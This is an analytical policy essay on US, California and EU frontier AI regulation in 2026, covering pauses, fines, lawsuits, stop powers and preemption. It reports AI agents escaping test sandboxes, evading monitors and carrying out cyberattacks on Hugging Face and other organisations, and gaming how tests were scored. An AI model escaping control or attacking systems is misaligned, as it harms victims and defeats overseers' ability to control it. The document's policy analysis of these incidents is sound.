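OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During research, the model has no live internet access, and OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees use the model for practical work, its alignment and system-level controls matter more, though OpenAI still monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

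Dario Amodei wants the law to require something similar. In his November essay, he proposed that companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block either step if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally sceptical of new AI rules, thinks it is practical in principle to evaluate a model before a laboratory uses it for internal research. He asks who would set the criteria, and doubts that a laboratory's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public deployment before internal research use, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with a laboratory's research tools. Such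 a requirement also seems backwards for a dangerous model, since the company would have to expose the public to it before its own researchers could use it.

### Disclosure and a cap on automated research

According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California's November recommendations would have developers report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

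Disclosure is the easier half to defend, because if the share rose from 5 to 25 percent in two quarters, officials would know something had changed without sending in investigators for eleven weeks. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that a 28 September paper by people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere also asked governments to gain insight into automated research quickly. The think tank IFP proposes that CAISI write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability.

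The cap on computing power for AI research is much harder to draft because it could cover far more than recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

**A coding assistant improves a training pipeline.** An engineer asks the assistant for a faster way to load data, reviews the code and adopts it. Because people are involved throughout, this isn't recursive self-improvement as the governor describes it. Lorica distinguishes a bounded improvement from one that improves the process of making further improvements, and a faster pipeline is arguably the latter because it speeds up the training of every later model. Counting this work under the cap would restrict much of a developer's ordinary engineering, but excluding it would miss much of the assistance that METR thinks is driving the present acceleration.

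**An agent runs experiments and selects the best.** A researcher sets a goal in the evening, the agent tries 200 changes overnight, and the researcher sees the best five in the morning. This should probably count, since the agent made most of the decisions. But the law would have to state whether to count the computing used to run the experiments or only the computing used to run the agent. It would also have to address companies that call the work human-led because someone spends ten seconds approving each list.

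**A model designs its successor.** The model chooses the architecture, the data and the training method, then starts the run without human approval. Any sensible definition covers this case. But a cap that covered only this case would restrict nothing today, and a company could reach a very fast pace through the first two kinds of work before the cap applied.

Legislators could therefore use a broad definition for disclosure, with coding assistants as a separate category, and apply the cap only to the second and third kinds of work. A cap on the share would still allow automated research to triple if a company tripled its total computing power. As models become more efficient, the same computing power will also produce more research.

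Amodei proposes a waiting period instead. Anthropic already bars a new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A qualified agency could extend the wait. In all three examples, an inspector would mainly need to check which model did the work, which the company's logs should record. An engineer could keep working with an older assistant in the meantime.

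The length of the waiting period matters a great deal at the current pace of development. A 90-day wait would have kept the internal model that Anthropic finished in July out of most research until October, when the company had finished or nearly finished two more. A 14-day wait would have changed very little. The rule also needs to define what counts as safety work, because an agent that builds better monitoring tools may also learn how to make training more efficient.

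None of this is law in California. Wiblin notes that Governor-elect Becerra welcomed the recommendations and named standards, verification, incident reporting and the emergency shutdown power, but not the cap. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement could become possible by the summer of 2027. That forecast may well be too early, but a law passed in 2027 would by default not take effect until January 2028.

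### The pauses of 2026

| Pause | What stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run also stayed on hold | An unreleased model's escape from its test environment | Two weeks; the largest run started on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Apparently its models' intrusions during tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
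| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access on 20 September | 11 days for reinforcement learning and internal use |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | No specific incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, to January |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI announced its August pause while it moved resources towards safety. Anthropic described its summer measures in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

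OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of agents against its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses and found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out harder routes, but the work produced useful repairs and the disclosure of a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses.

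Anthropic's delay, by contrast, wasn't a reaction to an incident. The company has moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security issues, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. It may extend the delay if progress by January is too slow. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is some evidence, though weak, that a company can slow down without a shareholder revolt.

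### Calls to slow down, and the objections

In June, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, with agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model, but gave few specifics. In September, Amodei (2026) argued much more directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it increasingly helped to build the next generation. He called for developers to accept embedded evaluators, for democratic governments and industry to set the pace together, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

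Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the essay. President Trump and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers train on, rejected a slowdown.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) shifts the argument from voluntary restraint to legislation. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, and would block models that pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety. He proposes no values for the thresholds and would leave them to an agency such as CAISI.

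Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions of the next word fragment are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely fragments.

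A regulator would struggle to use this perplexity measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning and stay below the limit. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and a regulator would probably have to rely mainly on those.

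Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but ignores the officials who would control it. He also thinks the rules would let established laboratories shut out newcomers, who can't afford the lawyers. The first objection is a good reason for courts to review a regulator's decisions. The second is weaker because Amodei would exempt smaller companies, though a challenger would still face the full cost of complying just as it caught up with the established laboratories.

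The most serious objection is that rivals won't slow down. OpenAI complains that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, despite Hassabis's support for the September essay. A law would solve this problem among American companies, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. A 90-day waiting period that delayed American progress by the full 90 days would use up about a quarter of a twelve-month lead, or half of a six-month one. Each wait should cause a smaller delay than that, because researchers could keep using older models, but every major new model would bring another wait. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter chip controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres, so his plan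 depends on those controls working.

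## Penalties, lawsuits and the power to stop a model

A developer that skips a required safety review faces few consequences unless someone can punish it or make it stop. Fines punish a developer for breaking a rule, even if no one was hurt. Liability makes the developer pay for harm that has already happened, while a stop order halts a model before it does harm.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to use filters against cyber misuse, then releases a model without them. California could fine the developer for breaking its promise. If a criminal then used the model to destroy a hospital's records, the hospital could sue the developer, but only a stop order could have prevented the release.

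### Fines for breaking a duty

The California Legislature left enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An early draft didn't specify an amount, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it comes to

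0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

| Rule | Maximum fine for this company | Time it takes to earn that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 11 days |

California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the European maximum. The American fines are also small compared with what a company can gain by breaking the rules. If a new model brings in a tenth of this company's revenue, each day's delay costs about $5.5 million, so skipping a one-day safety test would be profitable even if the company was certain to be fined $1 million. But a violation would also bring bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits from investors, which probably worry a large developer more than the fine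 does.

The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding documents or refusing access to a model. Without the records, an investigator may never prove the original breach.

### Liability for harm

The state fines don't compensate victims, who have to sue under general law. Most would need to show that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they would need to show only that a defective product caused the harm.

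SB 1047 would have added a narrow liability rule for AI, covering only mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Stein and Harris, 2025). In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris criticised the expert report that followed the bill's veto for barely considering liability, and predicted that this would stall such laws until at least 2026. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would establish federal product liability for AI (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

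Liability is attractive because legislators don't have to know which precautions work. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out. But Lorica asks how a court would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the business using it, and how insurers could price risks with so little history. The first question is hard to answer when a customer has changed an agent's permissions, but it barely arises in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents.

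Liability also works badly for the largest harms. A company with $50 billion in assets can't pay for a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. It can lose at most 5 percent of the damage it might cause, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful.

### The lawsuits so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His central claim is that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

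OpenAI has called the incident unprecedented. Its agents had earlier accessed the Australian Medicare portal, but OpenAI discovered this only in August, so it is poor evidence of what the company knew in July. Earlier escapes that OpenAI did notice would be much stronger evidence. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the company hasn't answered the state's detailed questions about the at least 80 incidents it has admitted. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public material and redacted messages.

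OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. It also complains that the lawsuit singles it out. This is a reasonable objection on grounds of fairness, but it may not help in court, because similar failures at other laboratories could make the attack look more foreseeable.

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. Courts can count differently when the violation is a misleading statement to the public. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the state's unfair-competition and false-advertising laws, largely by counting individual pieces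 of marketing.

The other remedies probably matter more. The Associated Press reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from risky practices and change how it operates, including by adding monitoring systems and secure test environments. If he wins, a court will have required a frontier developer to meet safety standards that the legislature has never written.

Days earlier, four nonprofits had gone further in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The complaint cites agents that tried to hack a university's digital library and got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, describes the suit as an attempt to freeze frontier AI development. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits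 must show that they lost money or property themselves, because the law requires this of private plaintiffs.

Other cases concern chatbots more than catastrophic risk. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally over ChatGPT, with claims including negligence and strict liability, and sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November, at least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general told Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to City & State PA (2026).

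Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the AI industry. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of that kind. It can obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

### Why the shutdown idea went away and came back

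The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed would have imposed a shutdown duty and barred developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critics feared it would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, then chose Fei-Fei Li, one of its prominent opponents, to help lead the group that recommended disclosure instead. SB 53 followed the group's advice and left out the shutdown duty.

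In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations, so the danger no longer looked hypothetical. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the governor's change of mind to those attacks and to public alarm after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone.

The federal government had also started restricting models without a law written for the purpose. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so, and quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, describing "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The export-control directive followed in June. Governments were already making release decisions by the summer of 2026, whereas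 in 2024 opponents of SB 1047 could argue that the state should stay out of them altogether.

California's November report also proposes letting the state order a company to shut down its model, where SB 1047 only required the company to be able to do so.

### Four stop powers compared

| Power | What officials must show | Who decides | When a court gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | That restricting or withdrawing the model is necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Afterwards |
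| California's November report (proposal) | An imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control | State officials | Afterwards |
| Anthropic's federal draft (proposal) | A foreseeable, imminent risk that the model will cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Before |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An "imminent catastrophic risk" from the company's actions | Secretary of Commerce | Afterwards, if the company sues |

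The European Commission already has the broadest formal powers. It can order extra safeguards if an official evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. These powers concern models on the European market, so they are poorly suited to a model that a company is only testing.

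California's order would take effect at once and stay in force unless a judge suspended it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate. UA.News describes the standard of proof as "compelling evidence", though legislators could well choose a lower one. CalMatters says the power is meant for companies that refuse to contain a system themselves.

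Anthropic's draft bill relies on outside evaluators to report imminent risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

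Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would be the only federal body that could suspend a model, and it could do so only through the court. On that reading, the draft would have prevented the June directive, which Commerce issued without going to a judge. Anthropic has an interest in that outcome, though other developers would benefit too.

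People who want stricter rules criticized the draft. Law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad", as quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the *FRONTIER Act*, especially on emergency shutdowns.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the aim was to let a court block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. That test is broader than the reported one, because a model can be dangerous and poorly safeguarded for months before any catastrophe is imminent.

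Anthropic made a similar proposal to California in a letter of 15 October. Under the proposal, evaluators would report to the attorney general, who could ask a court to halt a model's release, its internal use or further work on it, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its own letter five days later, OpenAI supported shutdown controls but not court orders to block risky models.

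The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development, with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) adds that an under secretary would write the detailed rules and review incident reports, so the same department would receive the reports and have the power to act on them.

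Other federal proposals take different approaches:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep working methods for suspending or shutting down their systems. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) describes planned responses that range from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers from deploying a system until they had given information about it to an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Here the model stays off the market until the company acts, so officials don't need to prove an emergency.
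- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

### The Hugging Face breach under two tests

Suppose California's proposal and Anthropic's federal draft had been law on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

The breach was the kind of event Anthropic's draft covers, since the agents had evaded their developer's controls and carried out a cyberattack. But Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That doesn't rule out a case, because the draft's legal test concerns future risk. Still, Commerce would probably have failed to persuade a judge that the same agents might soon cause a catastrophe, when they had just spent three days trying to learn how a test was scored.

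California could have ordered OpenAI to stop the evaluation that day without putting a figure on the damage. Hundreds of agents had escaped a sealed environment and attacked a company together, which looks like a serious risk of losing human control. The case for an order would have been weaker if OpenAI was already containing the agents, as it says it was. The least restrictive measure would probably have been to halt the tests while leaving the public version of ChatGPT running.

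The two tests therefore give different results mainly because loss of control is enough under California's test, while Anthropic's draft also requires a likely catastrophe. The timing of court review matters less here because neither power could have stopped this attack, which ended on 13 July, a week before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

### Should governments have a stop power?

The case for a stop power is that fines and lawsuits can't undo a catastrophe, and that a company under competitive pressure may be slow to switch off its most profitable product. If governments will intervene anyway, as they did twice in the first half of 2026, a statute would at least set out the grounds for intervention and how companies can appeal.

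A judge can already stop a company with a temporary restraining order under nuisance or unfair-competition law, sometimes within a day. A new power that also starts with a judge would therefore add less than it seems to. Its main additions would be a clearer test and expert evidence from the evaluators.

#### The evidence may come too late

An order to stop a model may be useless by the time anyone can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, as it would have been against the July attack. California's November report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, but companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. An off switch may also fail if agents have disabled the monitoring that staff rely on to know when to use it. Anthropic warned Newsom that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort.

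This objection shows that the power to stop a model can't replace monitoring and secure testing. It is a weaker argument against having the power at all, because an order could still prevent the next attack by the same model.

American workplace law has precedents both for letting a regulator order a stop itself and for making it go to court first. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order workers out immediately, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards. In most other workplaces, the safety agency has to ask a federal judge for an order. AI agents that can move across the internet in hours seem closer to the mine case, at least once they have escaped.

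#### Political misuse

An official who can shut down a model can also threaten to do so to a company he dislikes. A dispute in early 2026 over how the military could use Anthropic's models gives this worry some basis. During the dispute, the Department of War declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That same day, a department official had told the company that they were "very close" to a deal, according to an email quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. A federal judge later granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction.

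The case supports both sides. In the judge's preliminary view, the government misused a security power, and a court restrained it. But court review took weeks, which is a long time for a company whose main product is switched off. Bullock thinks distrust of the executive is a respectable reason for a weaker shutdown power.

A better compromise may be an immediate order that expires after a few days unless a judge confirms it. Officials could then act at once in an emergency but would soon have to show their evidence. California's proposal relies on the developer to seek an injunction, and a small developer might lack the money or the courage to do so.

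#### Hospitals and firms that depend on the model

When the government orders a model stopped, customers who have done nothing wrong lose it too. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive, and warns that companies may lose tools they can't easily work without. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent scans, for example, can't replace it that quickly.

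The financial cost also rises quickly. The company with $20 billion in revenue earns about $55 million a day, so shutting down everything for 18 days, as long as the June controls on Fable lasted, would cost it

18 × $55 million ≈ $990 million

That is nearly the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic under Anthropic's draft. The sum excludes customers' losses, the business they would move to other suppliers, and the value of lives. Still, it is a strong argument for narrow orders that end promptly. Anthropic suggests switching off a single agent or cutting off one customer. A law could also require developers to keep an older model ready for hospitals and other essential services.

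#### Open-weight models

The state could order an open-weight model's developer and the companies hosting it to stop distributing the file, but the order wouldn't affect copies already downloaded. For that reason, SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled.

A power to stop an open-weight model is therefore useful mainly before the weights are published, when officials have only test results and can rarely show that a particular disaster is imminent. Of the powers compared here, a rule like the Risk Evaluation Act's would suit these models best, because the developer would have to submit its evidence before anyone could download the weights. An emergency power alone could make matters worse, because a developer that expected an order might publish early to put its model out of reach, unless the law also imposed a penalty large enough to deter it.

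## Which governments make the rules

California can order a developer to shut down a model only if federal law leaves it that power. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to use it against state AI laws. Congress has so far refused to support this effort.

### How preemption works

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state law by saying so in a statute. Even when a statute doesn't say so, a court may find that it overrides a state law, usually because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress intended. A president's order can't override state law by itself, because the conflict has to be with a valid federal statute or a regulation made under one.

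Congress can set a ceiling, which state rules may not exceed, or a floor, which they may. If it required developers to report critical safety incidents within seven days, a ceiling would replace both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline. A floor would replace only California's, because New York's is stricter.

A floor is harder to apply when the laws differ in more than one respect. If the federal rule also covered near misses, New York's would be faster but narrower, and a court would have to decide which protected the public better.

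### The administration against the states

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Another attempt in Congress failed that year, and on 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national policy and withhold some broadband money from those states, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

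In the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House argues that state laws burden start-ups, force developers to build ideological bias into models, and reach beyond state borders. The first two objections hardly apply to California's SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for large companies and doesn't regulate a model's opinions. The third fits better, since developers train one model for the whole country. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that in effect set standards for pig farms in other states.

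The administration may have recognized this too. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, note that a leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as a burdensome law, while the published version doesn't mention it. The order also asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would preempt state laws, but Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt the commission has that authority.

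In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override existing and future state laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a different theory, that a federal regulatory scheme already preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By then Colorado had replaced its law with a weaker one, before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

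Political pressure has achieved more than legal argument. Utah's HB 286, which resembled SB 53, cleared a House committee unanimously. In February the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, has since unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce the bill.

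### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's alternative to state law is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Trump described it as corporate "self-policing". The name follows an order signed the same day that directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

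On 3 December US administration officials met the six signatories of the AI accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and a board committee should meet by the same day to review compliance, so it may be reviewing standards the company has just written.

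The dates at least make it obvious if a company does nothing. No court can enforce them, but these companies want government contracts and export licences, so they have some reason to avoid annoying the president. That gives the White House influence over the companies, though that influence may have little to do with safety.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The force is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report is due within 120 days, by about 1 February.

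The Super Intelligence Force's reported charter covers more than the Accord does. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes plans to examine whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The force's report will also cover the dangers of excessive regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Her criticism is fair because a task force can coordinate agencies but can't impose new duties on companies. The report could still matter if it persuades Trump to sign a bill.

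### What the next Congress can pass

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November (St. George, 2026, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*). By 1 December they had at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choices. The question combined the two, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than catastrophic risk.

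The president can veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," Trump said after the vote, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026).

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
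| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |

Finding four Republican senators looks possible, since several have pushed for AI rules themselves. Finding eleven who will defy the president is much harder.

Limits on chip sales to China have the best-documented bipartisan support. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries favoured putting them in this year's defence bill. Wiblin believes there are also bipartisan majorities for protecting model weights, and sees weaker signs of very large majorities for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches. He campaigns for strict rules and is partly guessing. But the *FRONTIER Act* had three Republicans and three Democrats as its first sponsors, which suggests some bipartisan support for disclosure, audits and incident reporting. More than two dozen House members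 from both parties have since formed an AI safety caucus.

Wiblin suggests attaching popular measures to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. But members were also voting for soldiers' pay, and some supporters might abandon the bill if it included a controversial AI clause.

The *FRONTIER Act* is becoming less bipartisan. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsor's summary listed existing laws in California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would displace, even though the word "new" might seem to spare them. The bill also dropped the whistleblower protections that were in the June discussion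 draft.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would make the federal rules a minimum for states instead of a maximum. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who hasn't accepted the changes. A stricter bill should do better in the new House, but it will be harder to get past Trump without Republican sponsors.

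### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of a single national rule argue that overlapping laws are expensive. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers all kinds of state AI laws. CCIA counted 131 such laws passed in 2025, and SB 53 was the first in the country to deal with frontier models.

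CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of conflict at a December debate. Some states require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict keeping the information needed to do it (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The frontier laws contain nothing like this. A developer can obey all three by following the strictest on each point:

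- report incidents within New York's 72 hours;
- register there;
- run California's anonymous channel for whistleblowers;
- hire an auditor for Illinois from 2028.

Meeting all these duties takes more work than obeying one law, but none of them contradicts another. Phillips-Robins and Singer likewise concluded that the feared patchwork of laws had mostly not appeared.

The national security argument is better. Pathogens and cyberattacks cross state lines, and the federal government has the classified knowledge to test for both. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This supports passing a federal law, but not removing state laws before that law works. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it supports the *FRONTIER Act* but wants state laws to stay until their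 federal replacements are ready.

Fiefia and others defend state laws as trials from which Congress can learn. The close agreement between the three states weakens this argument too. Congress would learn more from trials that differed, and California and New York are running nearly the same one. Illinois's audits will be a real difference, but a developer that sells in all three states will probably behave the same way in each, so nobody will be able to compare safety across them. States can still test whether a law can pass and whether officials can run it. For example, CSIS observes that the strictest state bills failed and the moderate ones became law.

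The states may not agree for much longer. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, wants the legislature to start strengthening the state's law in January, according to the Governor of California's *Leaders from across the country celebrate Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI framework* (2026). Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November. If California requires audits by verifiers it licenses and Illinois won't accept those audits, developers will pay twice for much the same work. The complaint about cost could therefore be much stronger by 2028.

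A federal floor wouldn't solve that problem, since the stricter state rules would remain. The best argument for a ceiling is that a floor would let one large state in effect set policy for everyone. If California capped the computing power that laboratories use for automated research, the cap would affect people in other states who never voted on it.

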